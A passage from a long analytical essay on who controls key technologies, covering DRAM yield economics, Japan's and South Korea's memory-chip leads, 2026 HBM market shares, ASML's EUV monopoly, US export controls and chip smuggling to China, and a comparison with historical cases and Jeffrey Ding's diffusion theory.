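| Wafers that survive processing | 70% | 80% |
| Chips that pass the first test | 20% | 40% |
| Chips that survive assembly | 85% | 90% |
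| Chips that pass the final test | 75% | 90% |
| Overall yield | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Good chips per wafer | 36 | 104 |
| Cost per good chip | about $28 | about $10 |

If the market price were $15, a company with the higher yield would make $5 on each chip, and one with the lower yield would lose $13.

The factory is the other large cost. A first-rate memory plant cost about $200 million in 1988, and its equipment was out of date within a few years. Spread over five years, the cost is $40 million a year, or $4 a chip at ten million good chips annually and $2 at twenty million. Companies also improve with practice, and in the 1970s the price of a bit of DRAM fell by about a third every time the industry's total output doubled. A company that builds early and on a large scale can therefore make chips for less than its rivals, but if demand drops, it is left with an expensive plant and chips it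 must sell at a loss.

### Japan takes the lead

Japan's government had helped domestic producers by restricting imports and foreign investment. When Texas Instruments wanted to manufacture in Japan in the 1960s, it had to accept a joint venture with Sony and license its patents to Japanese companies. Teece described this kind of forced licensing.

From 1976 to 1980 the trade ministry organized a research project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant putting far more components on each chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. The project cost about 70 billion yen, roughly $300 million, and the government paid around 40% of it. About 100 researchers from the companies worked in a joint laboratory, mainly on manufacturing problems that all the companies shared. The companies did the rest of the work themselves, then competed with one another to make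 the chips.

American companies' share of the DRAM market fell from about 70% in the late 1970s to about 20% by 1986, when Japanese companies had at least three-quarters. Quality was part of the reason. In 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that memory chips from its American suppliers failed several times as often as those from its Japanese suppliers. Financing was another reason. The Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics groups whose banks were willing to wait for returns, and they kept building plants through slumps in which smaller American companies cut back. The VLSI project probably helped, but its $300 million over four years was small compared with what the five companies were spending on factories at the time.

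The shift toward Japan was much smaller for chips as a whole. By Slomovic's figures, the American share of world integrated circuit production fell from 68% in 1978 to 62% in 1985, while Japan's rose from 18% to 30%. These figures include chips that companies made for their own use. Reports that Japan had 90% of the newest generation of DRAM left out IBM, which made huge numbers of memory chips for its own computers.

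Intel was among the companies that gave up DRAM. Its share of sales fell from more than 80% in the early 1970s to little more than 1% in 1984, and in 1985 it decided to leave the business and concentrate on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Intel had invented the microprocessor in 1971, and IBM had chosen an Intel model for its personal computer. Slomovic found some signs that Intel deliberately entered markets early and left when prices fell, and others that competition drove it out. Competition fits the DRAM case better, since Intel closed plants, laid off thousands of workers and lost more than $170 million in 1986.

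### The trade agreement and Sematech

Most American DRAM makers had already left the market when the United States and Japan signed a semiconductor agreement in September 1986. Japan agreed to stop its companies from selling chips below cost, and a confidential side letter recorded the expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. DRAM prices rose sharply, which hurt American computer makers and gave Japanese chipmakers large profits. Texas Instruments and Micron also benefited, as the main American companies still selling DRAM on the open market.

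The American industry's other answer was Sematech, a research consortium of fourteen companies in Austin, Texas, led by Noyce. The government contributed $100 million a year and the members $150 million. One of its main aims was to raise yields at the first electrical test, which four out of five 1103 chips had failed. American companies regained first place in world semiconductor sales in 1993, and Sematech's supporters gave it some of the credit. The consortium may have helped the makers of manufacturing equipment, but the recovery owed a great deal to Intel's microprocessors, which sold well for reasons unrelated to Sematech.

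### Why Japan's lead did not last

Samsung, a South Korean conglomerate, announced in 1983 that it would make DRAM. It licensed a design from Micron, an American company that needed the money, and had working chips within a year. Samsung then lost money for several years, but its other businesses and government-backed credit let it keep building plants. By the early 1990s it was the world's largest DRAM maker, and by the end of the decade South Korea had passed Japan in DRAM production. NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM operations into Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought Elpida and still runs its large DRAM plant in Japan.

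The trade agreement is more likely to have helped Samsung survive its early losses than to have ended Japan's lead, although some accounts blame it for Japan's decline. It raised prices just as Samsung needed revenue, and it discouraged Japanese companies from using price cuts to drive out newcomers. But Samsung had entered the market three years earlier, and the agreement also gave Japanese companies profits to invest in new plants. They still led in DRAM well into the 1990s.

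Another explanation is that Japanese companies kept making the kind of chip that had brought them success, very reliable memory for mainframe computers and telephone exchanges that had to run for decades. Personal computers needed cheap memory that would last a few years, and Samsung and Micron made it with simpler processes. Japan's financial crisis after 1990 also made it harder to pay for the next generation of plants. These explanations fit the timing better than the trade agreement does, and they fit the economics of DRAM, in which a company that skips a round of investment soon has higher costs than its rivals.

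The American move into processors and chip design explains the United States' recovery but not Japan's loss of DRAM. Processors were harder to replace than memory because customers' software would run only on compatible ones. Intel introduced its 386 processor in 1985 and refused to license it to the usual second suppliers. Its rival AMD did not release a compatible chip until 1991. For more than five years, Intel could set the terms of access to processors, which it had never been able to do with memory.

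Being first in DRAM gave Intel only a few years at the top of the market. Japanese companies led for roughly fifteen years because they invested heavily, and they lost that lead to South Korea, which invested even more.

### High-bandwidth memory in 2026

South Korean companies also make most of the memory that AI chips depend on. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips placed next to the processor and linked to it by thousands of short connections. Without it, an AI processor would be idle much of the time because data would arrive too slowly. Stacking makes yield even more important. If a factory adds each of 12 layers correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of the stacks will work, but at 95% only about 54% will.

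Three companies dominate production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). SK hynix told investors that rivals could not replicate its advantages "in a short period of time". But the investment firm Bernstein estimated that Samsung overtook it in the next quarter, with $8.7 billion in HBM revenue to SK hynix's $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). The estimate relies on regional export statistics, so it may be wrong. SK hynix had been slow to get customers' approval for its newest generation and had switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM.

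Memory makers get much of their bargaining power from being able to switch wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM. In May 2025, when the chip designer Nvidia began negotiating for the following year's HBM, buyers still largely set the price, according to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Ordinary DRAM then became scarce and expensive, which gave the memory makers a profitable alternative use for their wafers and let them demand more for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of the three companies' DRAM wafers by the end of 2027, up from 18% two years earlier.

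Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it signed multi-year contracts to secure memory, as 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*. Nvidia expected its gross margin to fall from 74.9% to between 71% and 72% because it could not raise prices on orders it had already accepted. SK hynix, a parts supplier, now has a higher operating margin than Nvidia, which designs the AI chips. SK hynix's margin was 80% in the third quarter, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Nvidia's was about 67%. The SK hynix figure covers all its memory, not just HBM.

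The shortage may also affect processor design. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026), Nvidia has considered using shorter stacks or an older generation of HBM in its planned Rubin Ultra processor.

Memory makers can raise prices and influence how many AI chips Nvidia can build, but they don't control how anyone uses the chips. Nvidia intends to charge more on new orders, so its customers will bear some of the cost. Nvidia can also make its three memory suppliers compete for its business once they have spare capacity, as it could just eighteen months earlier.

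## Chipmaking machines and export controls

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI processors but has no factories of its own. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, using machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Although the United States neither builds these machines nor makes most of the chips, its pressure has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. Since 2022, it has also limited which AI processors Chinese companies may buy through export controls, laws that forbid the sale of specified goods abroad or require a license for it.

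### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each one, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, washes part of the film away and etches the pattern into the material underneath. The projection step is called lithography, and it limits how small the transistors can be. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

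line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the film, the pattern and the lighting. It cannot fall below 0.25, and factories struggle to get it below about 0.3.

The best machines used to work with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, or millionths of a millimeter. Putting water between the lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion, raised the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.3, the machines could then print lines 43 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so EUV machines can print lines 12 nanometers wide even with an aperture of 0.33.

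Factories can print finer lines with DUV if they split one layer's pattern across several exposures. This is enough for the "7-nanometer" generation of chips (a trade label that no longer refers to the size of any part of the chip). But each extra exposure takes machine time, and an error of a few nanometers in aligning the patterns can ruin the chips, so yields fall and costs rise.

EUV light is very hard to produce. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at 200,000°C that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70% of the light at best, so less than 3% remains after ten mirrors. The light source must therefore be powerful. It produced about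 250 watts in the first machines that were fast enough for mass production. The largest models weigh 180 tons. A standard machine costs $200 million to $250 million, and Stanford University puts the price of a newer type with a wider aperture at nearly $370 million.

### Why ASML is the only supplier

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, showed in the mid-1980s that mirrors could project a pattern with extreme ultraviolet light. Few of his colleagues believed it would be practical. Bell Labs and the American nuclear weapons laboratories took up the idea, and in the 1990s three national laboratories, Livermore, Berkeley and Sandia, solved many of the basic problems. In 1997, when federal money ran short, Intel organized a consortium of chipmakers that paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue.

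The consortium needed a company to turn the research into machines. American lithography companies had lost most of their market to Nikon and Canon of Japan in the 1980s, much as American chipmakers had lost the DRAM market. American officials kept Nikon out because they did not want to strengthen Japan further. ASML was smaller and seemed harmless. The US government owned the patents, and Stanford University reports that nobody objected when ASML applied for a license.

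ASML's monopoly depended on funding and outside specialists as well as the license. Silicon Valley Group, the last large American lithography company, also had access to the research, but it was too small to pay for the development, and ASML bought it in 2001. Nikon and Canon worked on EUV separately and gave up. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but it told Reuters that it took nearly two decades and billions of euros to get from there to customers making commercial chips with the technology in 2019. It could keep going because its DUV machines sold well and because Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in it in 2012 and helped pay for the research. The most important of the outside specialists was the German company Zeiss, which needs months to make some of the mirrors.

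Japan and the United States made the discoveries, but control of production went to ASML, the company that kept developing the EUV machine for eighteen years. Gilli and Gilli's argument about accumulated know-how fits this history better than the first-inventor view. The American government kept some influence because an essential part of every EUV machine, the light source, still comes from the United States. It is made by Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013.

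### TSMC's factories

Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded TSMC in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and Philips, the Dutch electronics company that had helped set up ASML three years earlier. Most chip companies at the time made the chips they designed. TSMC made only other companies' designs, so customers did not have to worry that their manufacturer would compete with them. This allowed Nvidia and many other companies to enter the business without paying for a factory.

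TSMC could spread the cost of a factory over many customers and learn from all their orders. As the price of an advanced plant rose toward $20 billion, most of its competitors stopped trying to keep up, leaving only Samsung and Intel. Intel had led the effort to fund EUV research, but it then relied on DUV for too long and did not use EUV in mass production until 2023, about four years after TSMC and Samsung. By common estimates, TSMC now makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The American share of all chip production fell from 37% to 12% over three decades, according to Stanford University.

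### How American law reaches foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict what TSMC sells. American export law can cover a chip made abroad if the factory used American technology or equipment. In practice every advanced factory uses some, because American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make many of the machines that deposit and etch a chip's layers.

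The Chinese electronics company Huawei was the first large target. In 2019 the United States barred American companies from supplying it without a license, but Huawei kept buying processors from TSMC. In May 2020 the United States extended the rule to those processors, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although Huawei was one of its largest customers.

American officials relied more on diplomacy to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. They began pressing the Dutch government in 2018, after SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered one. The Dutch government did not renew the export license, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

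In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI processors and the equipment to make them. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. Without similar controls elsewhere, American toolmakers would simply have lost business to foreign competitors, so the US government pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to join. In 2023 both began to require licenses to export some advanced DUV machines, and the Dutch extended the requirement to older models in 2024.

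The allies may not tighten export controls much further. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China or servicing the ones already there. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Allied governments would have 150 days to bring their rules into line, according to *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (EconoTimes). The servicing ban may matter more than the sales ban, because without spare parts and skilled maintenance for the machines, China would gradually lose the use of factories it has already paid for. In November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

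### What Nvidia may sell to China

The rules for AI processors have changed almost every year. Nvidia responded to the early ones by designing chips that fell just below the limits.

| Date | American rule | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on computing power combined with the speed of connections between chips | A800 and H800, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Limits on computing power whatever the connection speed | H20, with much less computing power |
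| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| August 2025 | H20 licenses in return for 15% of the revenue | Few sales, because Chinese officials discourage buyers |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to allow the more powerful H200, with 25% going to the government | Licensed sales during 2026 |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips in other countries | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 and related chips |

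The US government collected its 25% by routing the H200s through the United States and taxing them as imports, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that runs the controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Either government could have caused it, since Beijing had already kept Chinese companies from buying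 the H20.

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also rent chips that it was not allowed to import, for example in a Malaysian data center. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

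The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials suspect that chips have been diverted to China through those countries. Many American-owned customers are exempt. The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced. That earlier rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models as well as chips.

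### What China can make

China produces fairly advanced chips without EUV machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor that SMIC had made on DUV machines. TSMC began mass-producing that generation of chips in 2018 and has since moved on to 2 nanometers.

China's greater weakness is the number of chips it can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI processors that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese capacity has probably grown since. But people involved in China's program told Reuters that the restrictions had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Memory is another constraint. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, when Chinese companies had barely begun to make it.

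China has made more progress with chipmaking machines than many forecasters expected. In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai started mass production of immersion DUV machines, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), which relies on a report by The Information. SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers were due to receive the first machines by the end of the year. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day.

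The forecast may still turn out to be roughly right. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. China also has to show that the new machines can run day and night with good yields, which a working prototype does not demonstrate.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had finished building a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. If China took as long as ASML did to get from a prototype to commercial chips, it would not have them until 2043.

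China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that the technology works, and it has hired people who helped develop it. Reuters' sources thought copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000. Much of the knowledge is tacit, so China has also tried to acquire it through practice. About 100 recent graduates take apart components of ASML machines and put them back together while cameras film their desks, and those who succeed receive bonuses.

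ASML has found it hard to protect its trade secrets. In 2019 it won $845 million from a former engineer it had accused of stealing them, but he declared bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing with government support.

The optics are the main obstacle. The researchers cannot get mirrors as good as Zeiss's, and the Chinese institutes that supply replacements still have to improve them considerably. The prototype also contains parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon, which middlemen may have helped to obtain. The project will struggle to build machines in quantity while it relies on salvaged parts.

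A second Chinese effort seems to be further behind. In the autumn of 2026, a startup called Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source. It said the device was 90% Chinese-made and promised to commercialize it within three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as 15 watts, about 6% of what ASML's first mass-production machines needed. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes experts who doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. That motive cannot explain the Shenzhen machine, because the government tried to hide it.

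### Smuggling

Processors are much easier to smuggle than 180-ton machines. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls. If the middle figure is about right, though, China was getting nearly as many processors from smugglers as Kessler thought Huawei could make.

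Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since Huang had a commercial reason to deny it, but he did not say how many chips were involved.

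Jensen Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. He wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. This does not rule out sales to customers it should have suspected. Senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and whose former executive, Alice Huang, had a relationship with Jensen Huang. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips to China. Nvidia has developed software to help detect smuggled chips, but he now thinks no company can stop the smuggling without the government's help.

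### Whether the controls slow China down

If the Dutch government had let SMIC have its EUV machine in 2019, SMIC would still have needed time to learn to use it. Intel had full access to the technology and needed until 2023, and SMIC would hardly have been faster. If China makes its first EUV chips in 2030, the controls will have delayed the country by up to seven years. The delay will be longer if the Korean experts are right, or if the first chips come years before mass production. People inside the Chinese program agree that the restrictions slowed it down, and they have less reason than American officials to exaggerate the effect.

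Critics of the controls reply that China would not be trying so hard without them. Its EUV project and recruitment drive both began in about 2019, just after the United States started pressuring the Dutch. Before then, Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines, so Chinese toolmakers had few demanding customers to learn from. The controls shut foreign competitors out of part of the market, which gave Chinese toolmakers those customers. James reports that Chinese toolmakers are already strong in etching and deposition, where their machines have become competitive much faster than in lithography.

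In December 2026 Dutch members of parliament wrote to the US Congress that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). They were defending ASML's sales, as Huang defends Nvidia's, but their argument is somewhat persuasive, because sales to China help pay for ASML's research and a total ban on its DUV machines would force Chinese factories to buy Chinese-made machines.

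The Chinese government would probably have pursued self-sufficiency in chips even without the controls, since it set up a large national fund for the industry in 2014, well before any of these measures. The controls did change the behavior of Chinese companies, which could no longer count on foreign suppliers.

Both effects are probably real, and they bear on different parts of control. The United States and its allies keep China behind for some years by refusing to sell. If they continued to sell, China would advance faster but remain dependent on foreign parts and servicing, which they could withdraw later. Neither approach will work once China can build its own EUV machines. Stanford University accepts that export controls can prolong a monopoly for a while, but warns that governments often treat the extra time as an end in itself. Seven years would matter a great deal if the most important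 AI systems arrive before about 2030, and much less if they arrive in the 2040s, when China may no longer need anything that ASML or Nvidia sells.

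## What decided control across the historical cases

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines has already lasted longer than the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, although no country mobilized its industry to build the machines. An explanation of who ends up controlling a technology has to fit both cases. The table covers the five questions for each technology, counting years from 1945 for the bomb, 1941 for short-wave radar, 1944 for jets, 1970 for memory chips and 2019 for EUV.

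| | Atomic bomb | Cavity magnetron | Jet engine | Memory chip (DRAM) | EUV machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew first | Germany (fission), Britain (a practical bomb) | Several countries had the idea; Britain had the first powerful tube that others could easily reproduce | Whittle in Britain, then von Ohain in Germany | IBM and Intel | NTT in Japan, then American laboratories |
| Who mobilized | United States | United States, Britain, Canada | Germany in the war; Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union after it | Japanese companies, then Samsung | ASML, partly with its customers' money |
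| What was hard to copy | The plants and, for a few years, the uranium supply | Little, with a sample and advice | Little in the 1940s, tacit know-how later | High yields and the money for new plants | Tacit know-how and the mirrors |
| Control after 5 years | The United States and the Soviet Union, each over its own bombs | Each government over its own radars | Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, each with its own industry | American companies | ASML makes them all; the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocks sales to China |
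| Control after 20 years | Five countries | Still no monopoly | Still no monopoly, but Pratt & Whitney leads in Western airliners | Japanese companies | Unknown until 2039 |
| How others got the knowledge | Gift to the United States, theft by the Soviet Union | Gift to the United States, capture by Germany | Gift to the United States, gift or sale to the Soviet Union, license to Pratt & Whitney | Licenses | License to ASML; China hires former engineers |

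The rows on control mostly record who could make the technology. They miss Britain's wartime veto over American use of the bomb.

### Four explanations

Production scale explains who had the bomb in 1945 and why American factories supplied so much of the Allies' radar. It also fits memory chips, where the companies that built the most plants usually had the lowest costs. It explains lithography least well, because ASML was smaller than Nikon when it got its license and won by working on one very difficult machine for two decades. Germany produced huge numbers of jet engines during the war but lost its jet industry because it lost the war, so its case is not strong evidence against the importance of scale.

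Tacit knowledge can explain control in the cases of ASML and today's airliner engines, and why Soviet engineers still needed four years to build the bomb once they had the design. Memory chips are harder to explain this way. By 1990 Japanese companies had more experience of mass-producing DRAM than anyone else, yet Samsung overtook them within about ten years of entering the business with a licensed design. Experience may have protected them so little because each generation of chips needs new plants and processes, whereas an engine maker can use what it learned about turbine blades for decades.

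The most obvious way to control a technology is to control an input it can't do without, such as the Zeiss mirrors and American light source in every EUV machine. Of the historical cases, the atomic bomb fits this explanation worst, though one would expect it to fit best. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade uranium ore, yet the Soviet Union had a bomb four years after the United States did. Fissile material has been a much bigger obstacle for smaller states, so whether an input is a bottleneck can depend on how much a country is able to spend to get it.

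Political choice explains why the United States got the magnetron and the jet engine when it did, because Britain gave it both. It explains least about memory chips. The American government tried to help its chipmakers compete with Japan's through trade pressure and research money, but South Korea overtook Japan instead.

Governments can also share any technology they have, but they can withhold only what others cannot make for themselves. Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear research in 1946, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The Dutch have refused to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, and this has worked because the machines are so hard to copy. The advantage therefore comes from know-how, plants or a scarce input, and laws and alliances determine what happens to it.

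### Losing a lead and keeping control

The cases are good evidence that an inventor who does not mobilize will lose the lead. They are much weaker evidence that whoever does mobilize will keep control, though people often infer this from the first claim.

None of the first inventors kept control through knowledge alone. Britain lost its lead on the bomb within about a year of the American commitment, Power Jets ended up as a research establishment, and NTT never became a maker of lithography machines. Some of these leads might have lasted longer if Britain had not given them away. Intel did build factories for its memory chips, but Japanese companies built more. Patents have helped inventors in other fields do better. Polaroid invented the instant camera, and in 1986 its patents forced Kodak out of the business.

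Mobilization gave the United States four years as the only nuclear power and Japanese companies a lead of about fifteen years in memory chips. The three big makers of airliner engines, and perhaps ASML, have the most durable positions, and all of them kept developing the same technology for decades. A single great effort seems to be enough to get a technology into production, but staying ahead takes continuous work, and even that did not keep the Japanese chipmakers in the lead once Samsung was willing to invest more.

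### Ding's three industrial revolutions

The five technologies all date from the twentieth century. Jeffrey Ding's *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021) covers a longer period and whole economies. It examines how new technology makes one great power more productive than another by comparing three industrial revolutions: the British one of 1780 to 1840, the one of 1870 to 1914 in which the United States overtook Britain, and the computer revolution of 1960 to 2000.

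The usual answer among scholars of international relations is that a country rises by dominating leading sectors, meaning new industries that grow very fast. It earns monopoly profits until others learn to imitate it, much as a company profits from a new product until competitors copy it. The standard examples are British cotton textiles and German chemicals. Ding argues that the larger gains come from general-purpose technologies, and that they come late, because such a technology does little for productivity until many industries have reorganized around it. The two theories therefore make different predictions:

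| | Leading sectors | Diffusion of general-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| When most of the gains come | Early, before imitators catch up | Decades after the invention |
| What gives a country its advantage | A monopoly on innovation | Wider and faster adoption |
| Where growth occurs | In a few new industries | Across many industries |
| Which skills matter most | Deep expertise in the new industry | A broad supply of ordinary engineers |

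The timing of Britain's growth does not fit the leading-sector theory, even though British cotton is its classic example. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), a review of Ding's later book, notes that productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. Ding gives more weight to iron. In an interview published by Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he explained that a new process made wrought iron cheap in the late 1700s but brought Britain little monopoly profit, because iron goods were a small share of its exports. The process began to affect growth around 1815, when precision machining and iron machinery spread. Britain had the mechanics to maintain these machines and adapt them to new uses, while France had too few to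 use them well.

In the second period Germany dominated chemicals, and Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science than the United States and made very sophisticated machine tools. But American factories used machine tools in far more industries, to make standardized, interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to the supply of engineers. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had weak ties to industry. In the United States the Morrill Act set up universities in every state to teach the mechanical arts, and private institutes and associations connected engineers in different industries.

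Electricity is the clearest example of a lead in diffusion without a lead in invention. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884 and their first electric trams between 1887 and 1896. Yet by 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which came second, and by 1913 it had more than twice Germany's capacity to generate alternating current. The United States had nearly one and a half times Germany's population, which explains part of the gap in generating capacity but very little of the gap in trams. Ding nevertheless looks to machine tools to explain America's rise, because on his theory electricity spread too slowly to have much effect in this period.

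Japan did not overtake the United States, although many people expected it to. Its companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, which should have put Japan ahead if dominance in leading sectors decided economic leadership. But its productivity stopped catching up in the 1990s, while computers spread more widely through the American economy, which had more computer scientists and software engineers to put them to use.

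Ding's theory is about national economic power, which is different from control of a technology. Japanese companies controlled most DRAM production in the 1980s, but the United States benefited more from computers. A century earlier, the American economy had overtaken Britain's with the help of machine tools that Americans had not monopolized and could not keep from other countries. Controlling a technology is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for gaining a great deal from it. Ding's theory would not have predicted ASML's monopoly, and it offers little guidance on what happens to a country that cannot buy the machines it wants to adopt.

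### Objections to Ding

Ding developed the thesis into a book in 2024. In a 2025 roundtable on the book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues welcomed his emphasis on diffusion but raised several problems with the theory. The roundtable includes Ding's reply.

The most damaging objection comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who point out that Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of training will spread a technology well. The institutions he credits range from evening lectures for British mechanics to American computer science degrees. He risks calling whatever training the winning country had effective because that country won, a criticism the YRIS review also made of Horowitz's organizational capital. Ding concedes that the form of training has changed, but he says its function has always been to widen and systematize engineering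 knowledge. Even then, having many engineers is not enough, because Germany had plenty, so Ding has to add that they must also have close ties to industry, and each added condition makes the theory harder to refute.

David Kang explains the Japanese case more simply, arguing that Japan was too small. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the American GDP per head to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan had about half of America's population and came close, with GDP per head peaking at around 85% of the American level and total GDP at 71%. These two figures cannot come from the same measure, since half the population with 85% of the GDP per head makes about 43% of the total. The 71% presumably reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Kang is therefore right about the size of the economy.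 His point about size does not affect Ding's evidence on productivity, because a small country can be more productive than a large one. But Kang also blames Japan's stagnation on political complacency and a failure to reform, which could explain the productivity record as well.

Daniel Drezner doubts that the theory is useful for forecasting, because nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has spread. Ding answers that patents give an early indication. One method counts the technical fields that appear among patents using a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also complains that the book leaves out politics, although adoption creates losers as well as winners. Ding agrees that the subject needs more work and suggests that governments neglect diffusion partly because its benefits go to many scattered users, while a policy for a single leading industry benefits a smaller,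 more definite group.

### Problems with the sample

Political scientists often warn against selecting cases by their outcome, and two of Ding's three cases had both a new technology and a change of economic leader. Ding answers that he wanted to trace how technology changes the balance of power, which does not require estimating how often it does so. He also deliberately chose periods that favored the rival theory, and added Japan, where the expected change did not happen.

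That is a reasonable defense, but only part of it applies to the bomb, radar, jets and chips. Those cases can show how inventors lost control, but not how often inventors lose. Writers on innovation picked some of them because the inventors lost, which makes a more interesting story than an inventor who built a factory and kept the market.

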